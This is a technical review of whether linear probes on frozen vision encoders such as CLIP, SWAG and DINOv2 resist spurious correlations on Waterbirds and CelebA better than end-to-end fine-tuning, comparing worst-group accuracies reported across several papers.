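# Do linear probes on CLIP features resist spurious correlations better than models trained end to end?

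## Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and the ways of using CLIP

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data although the feature does not define the label. Photographs of ducks usually show water, so a network can score well at recognising ducks by recognising water, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples of unintended spurious correlations. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of a tench, a type of fish, also show the angler holding it. Networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed from hospital to hospital.

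CLIP is a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector of numbers, called features. A linear probe adapts CLIP to a new task by freezing the encoder and training only a linear classifier on its features. Full fine-tuning, or end-to-end training, updates every weight in the network and takes more compute. The probe may depend less on misleading cues, since biased training data cannot alter a frozen encoder. But the probe itself still learns from the biased data, and if the features describe the background as well as the bird, it can use both. Published results conflict, partly because experiments that sound alike compare different things.

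### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset and pasted them onto water scenes (oceans and natural lakes) or land scenes (bamboo and broadleaf forests) from the Places dataset. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds (gulls, pelicans, albatrosses) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The bird defines the label, so it is the core feature, and the background is the spurious attribute.

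In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The images fall into four groups by label and background. The second dataset in the table, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. The counts come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
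|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
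| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

(Some papers swap the Waterbirds names. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water, and so do Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. The dataset's makers describe the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, which agrees with the table.)

Suppose a classifier receives only the background and predicts "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. It correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It misclassifies all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land, so its accuracy on both minority groups is 0%. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, its accuracy is 50%.

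CelebA is a little different because gender alone is not enough to classify hair color. Women make up 94% of the blond faces in the training set but also 52% of the others, so a classifier that labeled every woman "blond" would mislabel 71,629 of them. A classifier can still use gender by never labeling a man "blond". That rule mislabels only 1,387 training images (0.9%), all from the one minority group, blond men. The test set has just 180 blond men, so each one changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

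### Worst-group accuracy and the two averages

Researchers measure dependence on a spurious attribute mainly by worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any group, or $\min_g a_g$, where $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$. The classifier that receives only the background has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, regardless of its average accuracy.

Papers nearly always report an average next to it, and here two conventions are in use. Both have the form $\sum_g p_g a_g$, where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$, but the shares can come from the training set or from the test set. Take a classifier with accuracies of 99% on landbirds on land, 85% on landbirds on water, 66% on waterbirds on land and 96% on waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 66%. With training shares, its average is

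$$\frac{3{,}498\cdot 99 + 184\cdot 85 + 56\cdot 66 + 1{,}057\cdot 96}{4{,}795} \approx 97.4\%,$$

and with test shares it is

$$\frac{2{,}255\cdot 99 + 2{,}255\cdot 85 + 642\cdot 66 + 642\cdot 96}{5{,}794} \approx 89.6\%.$$

The first figure is the adjusted average and the second is the raw average. They differ by almost eight points even though the predictions are the same.

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class of the test set so that the rare groups would have enough images for a reliable estimate. Had they kept the 95-to-5 split, only about 64 of the 1,284 waterbirds in the test set would have been on land, instead of 642. Because of the balancing, plain test accuracy no longer estimates accuracy on data like the training data. The adjusted average corrects for this by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Later papers often use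 this adjustment too, for example *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022).

Some papers report a weighted average accuracy and others a raw one, and the two can appear side by side. Mehta and colleagues report the raw average, which is accuracy across all images. In the same column they include a figure from earlier work, an average of 97.3% for a fully fine-tuned network with a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. That average cannot be raw, because even if the worst group is one of the smallest, with 642 test images, an accuracy of 72.6% means about 176 errors. Those errors are 3.0% of the whole test set, so the raw average could be at most 97.0%. Worst-group accuracy involves no weighting, so it can still be compared across the column.

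### Training with and without group labels

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the classifier does on one image. The formula does not include the groups, and the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the terms in the sum.

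Large networks trained with ERM can fit the rare group's training images and still generalize poorly to new images from that group. Sagawa and colleagues fully fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On the test set, its adjusted average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the same procedure gave 94.8% and 41.1%.

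GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the average loss of the worst-off group, $\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$. It gives each group a weight and raises the weights of high-loss groups during training. This requires a group label for every training image. GroupDRO also needs strong regularization (a heavy penalty on large model weights, or early stopping) to reach its best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 91.4% against 63.7% for tuned ERM.

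A method that doesn't use group labels in training may still depend on them for its result, through the choice of settings such as the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the number of passes through the data. The usual procedure is to train with several settings and keep the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires knowing the group of every validation image.

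Weight decay can have a large effect on worst-group accuracy. In one set of ERM runs on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues raised the weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 with the other settings unchanged. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1%, while the adjusted average fell from 98.1% to 94.4%. Here the model with the higher average also had the higher worst-group accuracy, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. In the CelebA runs of Sagawa and colleagues, a stronger weight penalty raised ERM's average test accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%.

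Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly all methods in this literature tune on group-labelled data, and they argue that anyone who has such data should also train on it. The Waterbirds validation set is unusually useful for tuning because it is balanced like the test set. It has 133 waterbirds on land, whereas a sample with the training set's proportions would have about 13. The dataset's creators say that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier. Mehta and colleagues correctly claim that their probes need no group information from the training set, but they tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each encoder and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to compute.

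### What CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP to match images with their captions. The model has an image encoder and a text encoder. It maps each encoder's feature vector through a linear projection into a space shared by images and texts, then scales the result to length one. If $u_j$ is the resulting vector for image $j$ and $t_j$ is the vector for its caption, then $u_j^\top t_k$ is the cosine similarity of image $j$ and caption $k$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

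Training proceeds in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. For each image, the model has to pick its own caption out of all $N$; for each caption, its own image. The loss is the average of the two tasks:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_j^\top t_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_j^\top t_k/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_j^\top t_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{u_k^\top t_j/\tau}}\right].$$

The learned temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar pairs from less similar ones. Minimizing the loss pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other 32,767 captions in the batch, which is why CLIP's training is called contrastive.

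This objective does not train the encoder to separate an object from its surroundings. If a caption mentions the lake, or the lake helps distinguish one duck picture from another, representing water lowers the encoder's loss. Whether that does harm later depends on how the classifier uses the features.

### Zero-shot classification, linear probes and full fine-tuning

Zero-shot classification needs no training on the new task. One writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and runs it through the text encoder to get a vector $t_c$. An image with vector $u(x)$ then receives the label whose description is nearest:

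$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; u(x)^\top t_c.$$

Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot CLIP is already a linear classifier on the image vector. Its weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images.

A linear probe has nearly the same form, but it learns its weights from the training set. With $h(x)$ for the features from the frozen encoder, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \left(w_c^\top h(x) + b_c\right),$$

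and training adjusts only the vectors $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$. If the feature vector has 1,024 entries and there are two classes, that makes 2,050 adjustable numbers. With two classes one weight vector $w$ is in fact enough. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, code the labels as $y_i = \pm 1$, centre the features, and write the loss, apart from the constant term, as

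$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i w^\top h(x_i)}\right) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is ERM with the logistic loss, and the second penalizes large weights. The penalty's strength is written $\lambda$ here instead of the original $\tau$, to avoid confusion with CLIP's temperature.

Two probes on the same CLIP model can differ in the features they use and in how they are fitted. For CLIP's vision transformers, Radford and colleagues use the features before the projection into the common space. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) trains its probes on the projected embeddings that it also uses for zero-shot classification. The CLIP paper fits its probes with a standard solver for logistic regression and searches for $\lambda$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$, while Mehta and colleagues make 20 passes through the data in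 small batches.

Full fine-tuning usually keeps the probe's formula, $\arg\max_c (w_c^\top h_\theta(x) + b_c)$, but ERM now adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ together with $w_c$ and $b_c$, starting from the pretrained values. CLIP can also be fine-tuned with the contrastive loss it was pretrained with. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works on Waterbirds. Each label becomes a set of captions from 80 templates, such as "A photo of a {label}", and training matches the images with those captions.

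Fine-tuning tends to give higher ordinary accuracy than linear probing. Radford and colleagues cite earlier work in which it beat linear classifiers on most image datasets. But they evaluated CLIP with linear probes because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn.

Their paper also makes an early version of the robustness argument, that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit a correlation found only in one dataset, because it never trained on that dataset. A footnote adds that the model can still exploit correlations that the dataset shares with the pretraining data. The link between ducks and water is probably one of these, but the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA may not be, since Yang and colleagues report that CLIP's pretraining did not produce it.

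The argument that zero-shot models are protected from spurious correlations does not extend to linear probes, because a probe is trained on the dataset. When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet using CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven related datasets with other kinds of images fell slightly. They said they could not confidently answer whether the gain came from spurious correlations or whether end-to-end fine-tuning would behave the same way.

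### Two comparisons under one name

This report's question can mean two things, depending on which model is trained end to end.

The model trained end to end may be a smaller network that started from ImageNet weights, typically a ResNet-50. Mehta and colleagues ran this kind of comparison, although their large frozen encoders are not CLIP models. The comparison is sensible for someone choosing between two systems, but it is weak evidence about probing because the encoders differ in more than whether they are frozen. When one of them is CLIP, they also differ in the amount of pretraining data (400 million captioned images against 1.28 million labelled ones), in the training objective, and often in size and architecture. If the CLIP probe has the higher worst-group accuracy, the choice of encoder may explain the entire difference, and the same encoder might have done even better after full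 fine-tuning.

The other possible baseline is the same CLIP encoder, fully fine-tuned on the same biased images. Both models then share pretraining data, objective and architecture, so any difference between them comes mainly from letting the task change the encoder. This is the comparison that tests whether freezing the encoder protects against spurious correlations. A CLIP probe could beat a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and still lose to a fine-tuned CLIP.

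In the literature, "fine-tuned CLIP" does not always mean that every weight was updated. Yang and colleagues' method updates only the projections into the common space. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses "ERM-tuned CLIP" for a model in which only the projection head was trained. Such a model has a trained linear layer on a frozen encoder, so in this respect it is closer to a linear probe than to full fine-tuning.

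## Linear classifiers on very large frozen encoders

The strongest early case for frozen features is a short 2022 paper from Meta AI, in which Mehta and colleagues argued that a good enough pretrained encoder makes special training methods unnecessary on Waterbirds. With such an encoder, an ordinary linear probe reaches about the same worst-group accuracy as methods that retrain a whole network using group labels. If the argument is right, it should also hold for CLIP.

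### Twenty-eight encoders, one kind of classifier

The experiment covers 18 architectures from the ResNet, RegNet and vision transformer (ViT) families. ResNets and RegNets are convolutional networks. ViTs cut an image into square patches and relate the patches to one another through attention. In a name such as ViT-H/14, the letter gives the network's size (S, B, L, H and G run from small to giant) and the number gives the patch width in pixels.

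Some of the networks had only ImageNet pretraining. Others came from SWAG. For that project, described in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) collected 3.6 billion public Instagram photographs and trained networks to predict which of about 27,000 hashtags the poster had attached. Hashtags are noisy labels (#repost, for example, describes nothing in the picture), but they cost nothing to collect. The rest of the networks had SWAG pretraining followed by further training of all weights on ImageNet. Each combination of architecture and pretraining counts as one encoder, for a total of 28.

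Every encoder got the same kind of ERM probe, with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over three random seeds, for the ResNet-50 and every architecture with SWAG pretraining.

| Frozen encoder | ImageNet only | SWAG only | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 | – | – |
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
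| RegNetY 128GF | – | 84.4 | 87.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1 | 90.1 |

With ImageNet pretraining alone, a bigger network hardly helps. All 16 such encoders score between 57.8% (ViT-B/32) and 69.7%, and the top score belongs to the ResNet-50, ahead of ResNets with 101 and 152 layers. In the four architectures tested with both kinds of pretraining, replacing ImageNet with SWAG's hashtag data raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 16 points. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper, because the architecture and the probing procedure stay fixed while the pretraining changes. Larger networks also do better within each family of SWAG encoders.

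The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy also shrinks, from 15.4 points for the ResNet-50 (85.1% overall, 69.7% worst-group) to 5.1 points for the best ViT-H/14 (95.2% overall, 90.1% worst-group).

### The fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 baselines

Mehta and colleagues compare these probes with published results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned end to end on Waterbirds. In their table, worst-group accuracy is 72.6% for ERM, 86.7% for Just Train Twice (JTT) and 89.2% for GroupDRO. JTT trains a first model briefly, gives extra weight to the training images it misclassified, and trains a second model. It uses group labels only to choose hyperparameters.

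The frozen ViT-H/14 scores 90.1%, higher than all of these, and Mehta and colleagues call the result state of the art. That claim is a bit too strong, because the margin over GroupDRO is 0.9 points, equal to the standard deviation of their own score across seeds, and Sagawa and colleagues had already reported 91.4% for GroupDRO. Still, it is striking that a linear probe trained without group labels roughly matched an elaborate method that needs them.

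The winning encoder's advantage may come from its scale rather than from freezing. It has about 630 million weights, against roughly 24 million in a ResNet-50, and was pretrained on nearly 3,000 times as many images. Only the ResNet-50 was tested both frozen and fine-tuned with the same architecture and pretraining data. It scored 69.7% frozen and 72.6% when fully fine-tuned with ERM, so freezing did not help in the fairest comparison available.

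Even that small deficit means little, because the ERM baseline varies so much between papers. The runs by Sagawa and colleagues and by Kirichenko and colleagues in the previous section ranged from 24.1% to 74.9%. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained for ten passes with a deliberately simple recipe, kept the final network without any selection, and got 51.6% (on a pooled evaluation set, so the images differ slightly). All of these baselines fit the description "ResNet-50, ImageNet, ERM", and the frozen score of 69.7% falls inside their range. Whether freezing appears to protect a ResNet-50 therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with.

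The averages in the table also don't help us compare the classifiers. The 97.3% for the ERM baseline cannot be a raw average, as the previous section showed, while the 85.1% for the frozen ResNet-50 is one, so we can learn little from the twelve-point difference between them. For the other baselines, we can't calculate which kind of average the table reports. For example, EIIL, a method that infers the groups, has a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% and an average of 96.9%. Its raw average could be as high as 97.6%, so 96.9% might be raw or adjusted.

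### Why did more ImageNet training help?

Further training on ImageNet raised the SWAG ViT-H/14 probe's score from 82.1% to 90.1%. Without that step, the probe would have scored below JTT. ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, including albatross, pelican, junco and goldfinch, so the extra training may simply have taught the encoder to recognize the kinds of birds in Waterbirds.

Singh and colleagues warn that networks pretrained on ImageNet have overestimated accuracy on CUB, because ImageNet contains 5% of the CUB test images, a figure they take from *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018). The Waterbirds test birds come from the same CUB test images, but the overlap is too small to explain the 8.1-point gain. If the worst group is one of the two with 642 test images and the shared photographs are spread evenly, about 32 of the 642 are shared. The SWAG-only probe misclassified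 about 18% of its worst group, so perhaps 6 of the 32 were errors, and correcting all 6 would add 0.9 points. A gain of 8.1 points requires about 52 corrections, which is more than the number of shared images.

The bird classes are harder to rule out. Training on labelled bird species teaches an encoder to represent beaks and plumage, which a Waterbirds classifier needs. They can't be enough on their own, because the 16 encoders with only ImageNet pretraining had the same classes and the same shared photographs, and none reached 70%. They might still matter in combination with the hashtag data. Repeating the ImageNet step without its birds would show whether they do, but Mehta and colleagues did not try it.

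Larger images may explain much of the gain. Singh and colleagues pretrained on images 224 pixels wide and used larger ones for the ImageNet step, with 384 pixels for the RegNets and ViT-B/16, 512 for ViT-L/16 and 518 for ViT-H/14. In the table, the four encoders that moved to 384 pixels gained between 2.3 and 3.0 points, and the two that moved to 512 or 518 gained 8.2 and 8.1. Network size does not explain this pattern, since the RegNetY 128GF is slightly larger than the ViT-H/14 and gained only 3.0. Mehta and colleagues do not give the size of the images they fed to the encoders. If they used the size each network had last trained on, part of the apparent benefit of ImageNet labels would come from higher resolution.

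*$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) provides independent evidence that image size can matter this much. It fitted probes on Waterbirds to one family of frozen encoders at both 224 and 518 pixels. The larger images raised worst-group accuracy by 8.9 points for the small encoder and 5.9 for the base one, but only 1.0 for the large one.

### Large-scale pretraining without freezing

If pretraining accounts for most of the robustness to spurious correlations, it should also help networks when all their weights are fine-tuned. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) tested this in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* by fully fine-tuning vision transformers and ResNets on Waterbirds with plain ERM. Half of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) and half on ImageNet-21k (12.8 million by their count).

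| Fully fine-tuned network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, base | 44.6 | 89.3 |
| ViT, small | 46.7 | 85.5 |
| ViT, tiny | 41.8 | 71.7 |
| ResNet, 50 layers, triple width | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| ResNet, 101 layers | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 63.5 | 75.1 |

These are again worst-group accuracies in percent. The base transformer scored almost 45 points higher with the larger pretraining set, but the number of images may not explain the whole gain, because the smaller set's transformers are DeiT models, whose pretraining also used different image augmentation. With the larger set, the base transformer trained end to end reached 89.3%, within a point of Mehta and colleagues' best frozen encoder, with about a seventh of the weights and far fewer pretraining images.

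Worst-group accuracy can also be low because some birds are hard to recognise on any background, so Ghosal and colleagues tested reliance on the background more directly. They cut out each of the 11,788 CUB birds and pasted it once onto water and once onto land. They then counted how often a network that had classified one picture correctly gave the other the same label. The base transformer did so for 93.9% of pairs after ImageNet-21k pretraining and for 71.9% after ImageNet-1k pretraining.

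Their explanation is that a well-pretrained network generalizes better from the few training images that break the correlation. The base and small transformers and the ResNets, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fitted all their training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but the transformers generalized better to new images. Two other results fit this explanation. When Ghosal and colleagues removed most of the 56, leaving as few as five, worst-group accuracy fell for both the small transformer and the 50-layer ResNet, and the ResNet ended up near chance. The small transformer's accuracy on minority examples also kept rising until about the 50th pass through the data, while its average test accuracy stopped rising after 30.

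Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of how freezing affects a base-size transformer with 16-pixel patches. After ImageNet-1k pretraining, the frozen version scored 65.3% and the fine-tuned one 44.6%. After larger-scale pretraining, the frozen version scored at most 77.8% and the fine-tuned one 89.3%. Freezing seems to help a weakly pretrained encoder and hurt a strongly pretrained one, but this reading is tentative because the weights, pretraining data and tuning all differ between the papers.

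### DINOv2 and the figures in 2026

The best recent probe results on Waterbirds come from DINOv2, Meta's vision transformers trained on 142 million images without labels or captions. Rammohan and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the frozen features without using group labels in training. The table lists their worst-group accuracies next to probe results from *DINOv2* (2023) on a different task, classifying unaltered CUB photographs into 200 bird species.

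| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | Weights | Waterbirds worst group, 224 px | Waterbirds worst group, 518 px | CUB species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 72.7 | 81.6 | 88.1 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 84.0 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 89.3 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 92.8 | – | 91.6 |

The largest encoder reached 92.8%, above both the 2022 result of 90.1% and GroupDRO's 91.4% on a ResNet-50. Octadion and colleagues' probe of the base encoder reached about 84%, the same as here. This agreement is reassuring because baselines in this literature vary by tens of points.

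As the last column shows, a linear classifier on the smallest encoder's features identifies the right species out of 200 in 88.1% of photographs. Yet on Waterbirds, where it only has to tell two kinds of bird apart, a probe on the same encoder gets 27% of its worst group wrong. From the smallest encoder to the largest, species accuracy rises by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by 20. So the small encoder probably represents the bird well enough, but its features also contain the background, which a classifier trained on biased data will use.

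Cropping points the same way. When Rammohan and colleagues kept only the middle of each picture, which removes much of the background, the probe on ViT-S rose from 72.7% to 78.7% and the one on ViT-G from 92.8% to 94.9%. (This works partly because Waterbirds tends to put the bird in the middle.)

These results do not automatically carry over to CLIP. In the same experiments, a frozen ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, scored 69.2%, about 20 points below the DINOv2 encoder of the same size. OpenCLIP was trained on around two billion captioned images and DINOv2 on 142 million images, so the amount of pretraining data cannot be the only factor. There seem to be no published Waterbirds probes of two newer encoders, DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP 2, which was trained on images and text. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a probe on the largest DINOv3 model classifies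 CUB species with 92.4% accuracy, but the small DINOv2 encoder shows that species accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) includes SigLIP 2 results, but they are for pictures of vehicles.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) tested the same base-size DINOv2 encoder both frozen and fully fine-tuned, a comparison missing for Mehta and colleagues' large encoders. Full fine-tuning on the biased Waterbirds images, with no correction for the bias, raised accuracy from 88.5% to 95.8%. These figures are for the group that is rarest in training, which need not be the group with the lowest accuracy. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 72.6% to 76.8% on a cat-or-dog task in which most training dogs are outdoors and every test picture is indoors.

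A high score on Waterbirds does not guarantee a high score on other benchmarks. The giant DINOv2 encoder's worst-group accuracy was 92.8% on Waterbirds but 52.4% on one of the hard versions of Spawrious, a set of dog images in which each breed is paired with certain locations. On a MetaShift task where all cats are indoors and all dogs outdoors in training, and the reverse in testing, the same encoder scored 76.8%, slightly less than the smaller ViT-L at 79.2%.

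Frozen probes do even worse on CelebA. Octadion and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 20.3% for a frozen probe on the base DINOv2 encoder, compared with 39.6% for their fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. The small encoder in Rammohan and colleagues' experiments classified 94.2% of all test faces correctly but only 31.1% of the blond men. The distracting feature in CelebA is the person's face and body, which a general-purpose encoder picks out as the main object. Cropping to the regions the encoder attends to lowered accuracy on blond men to 23.3%. Training a small add-on of about 3,000 weights to move the crops to the hair raised it to 66.1%, with the encoder still frozen.

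## Linear probes on CLIP from ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14

On Waterbirds, ERM probes on CLIP stay well below the 90% worst-group accuracy that the best SWAG and DINOv2 encoders reached. The main source, a 2022 study by Zhang and Ré, also measured zero-shot classification, which involves no training on the biased images. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% for a probe on CLIP's ResNet-50, which is probably too low to be a fair measure of the encoder.

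### Probes, adapters and zero-shot classification

Zhang and Ré ran each image through a frozen CLIP encoder once and compared classifiers on the embeddings. They tested the zero-shot classifier, an ERM linear probe and an adapter, which is a small two-layer network that transforms the image's embedding before comparing it with the class descriptions. They used group labels only on the validation set, to choose the training settings, stopping point and zero-shot prompt wording by worst-group accuracy.

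The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the average in parentheses.

| Dataset | CLIP encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6 (92.2) | 7.9 (93.5) | 60.8 (96.0) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 (87.3) | 65.9 (97.6) | 78.4 (97.8) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0 (81.9) | 11.9 (94.7) | 36.1 (94.2) |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1 (71.9) | 28.3 (94.7) | 36.7 (94.2) |
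| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0 (86.7) | 53.3 (90.8) | 70.7 (94.0) |
| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0 (86.6) | 84.0 (98.6) | 82.7 (98.2) |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 39.1 (69.9) | 51.3 (77.7) | 68.8 (86.0) |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 72.0 (93.2) | 87.5 (96.1) | 87.0 (96.9) |

On Waterbirds, the probe scores 29 points lower than zero-shot classification with one encoder and 40 points higher with the other. On CelebA, it scores lower with both. The ResNet-50 probe correctly classifies about 21 of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, compared with about 133 for the zero-shot classifier, but its average accuracy is almost 13 points higher.

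The CelebA comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gender, because the two classifiers make opposite kinds of mistakes. Blond people are about 15% of the dataset, and the zero-shot ResNet-50 classifies at least 74% of them correctly, so they can account for at most 4 of its 18 points of average error. Nearly all its other mistakes must be people with dark or grey hair whom it labels blond. The probe, trained on data where blond hair is uncommon, labels far fewer people blond. Some of its 62-point deficit on blond men may therefore come from predicting blond less often overall, and the rest from gender.

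Zhang and Ré also tried WiSE-FT, which mixes the weights of the probe with those of the zero-shot classifier. Both are linear in the embedding, so the mixture is too. With the proportions tuned on the validation set, the ResNet-50 mixture reached 85.6% on CelebA, higher than either classifier alone. A linear classifier on the frozen features can therefore recognise most blond men, but plain ERM did not produce one that does.

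The probe helps on the other two datasets. Living-17, from the BREEDS benchmark, has 17 broad animal classes, and its groups are the kinds of animal within each class, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes. Zhang and Ré list the groups as balanced, with 1,009 to 1,076 training images each. (This is a little puzzling, since they also describe adding only 5% of the images of some subclasses to the training set, which should make those subclasses rare.) The probe raised worst-group accuracy by 47 points with the ResNet-50 and by 80 with ViT-L/14. But Living-17 has no misleading cue like the water behind a bird, since being a gibbon doesn't point to the wrong class. The result shows that labelled images can improve a poor zero-shot classifier when the data contain no obvious shortcut.

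CIFAR-10.02 helps separate the effect of rarity from that of spurious correlation. It mixes small photographs from two collections, and within a class the larger group can have 4,039 images and the smaller 431. The probe still gained 12 and 15 points. Each class contains images from both collections, so a classifier gains little by using an image's source to predict its label. A rare group alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a probe worse than zero-shot classification.

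### Is the 7.9% figure right?

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training linear classifiers without group labels, reports ERM probe results for three more CLIP encoders. The next table lists these with the other published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

| CLIP encoder | Source of the probe score | Zero-shot | ERM probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 36.6 | 7.9 |
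| ResNet-101 | Zhu and colleagues | 33.6 | 62.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | Zhu and colleagues | 47.0 | 56.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Zhu and colleagues | 34.0 | 66.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Zhang and Ré | 25.7 | 65.9 |

Four of the five probes score within ten points of each other, and the ResNet-50 scores 49 points below the lowest of them. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 is also close to these four, at 69.2% in the experiments of Rammohan and colleagues. It would be odd for the ResNet-50 to score so far below the ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same family trained on the same data.

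Zhu and colleagues also report the 7.9%, but they copied it from Zhang and Ré. Their ERM results for the ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, CelebA and Living-17 match Zhang and Ré's to the decimal in all twelve numbers, although they describe a different learning rate and different starting weights. Separate runs would be unlikely to match that closely. They then use the copied figure as the baseline when analyzing their own method, which reaches 84.3% with the same encoder, so the improvement looks like 76 points.

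*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (February 2022) provides an independent measurement, reporting a worst-group accuracy of 56.9% for logistic regression on CLIP features, against 43.5% for zero-shot classification. The encoder is very likely the ResNet-50, the only CLIP image encoder the paper names, though it does so when describing another part of the method.

The same paper also fitted this kind of classifier to a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. The probe scored 32.2%, four times as high as Zhang and Ré's probe, even though it had no training examples that favored using the bird over the background and theirs had 240.

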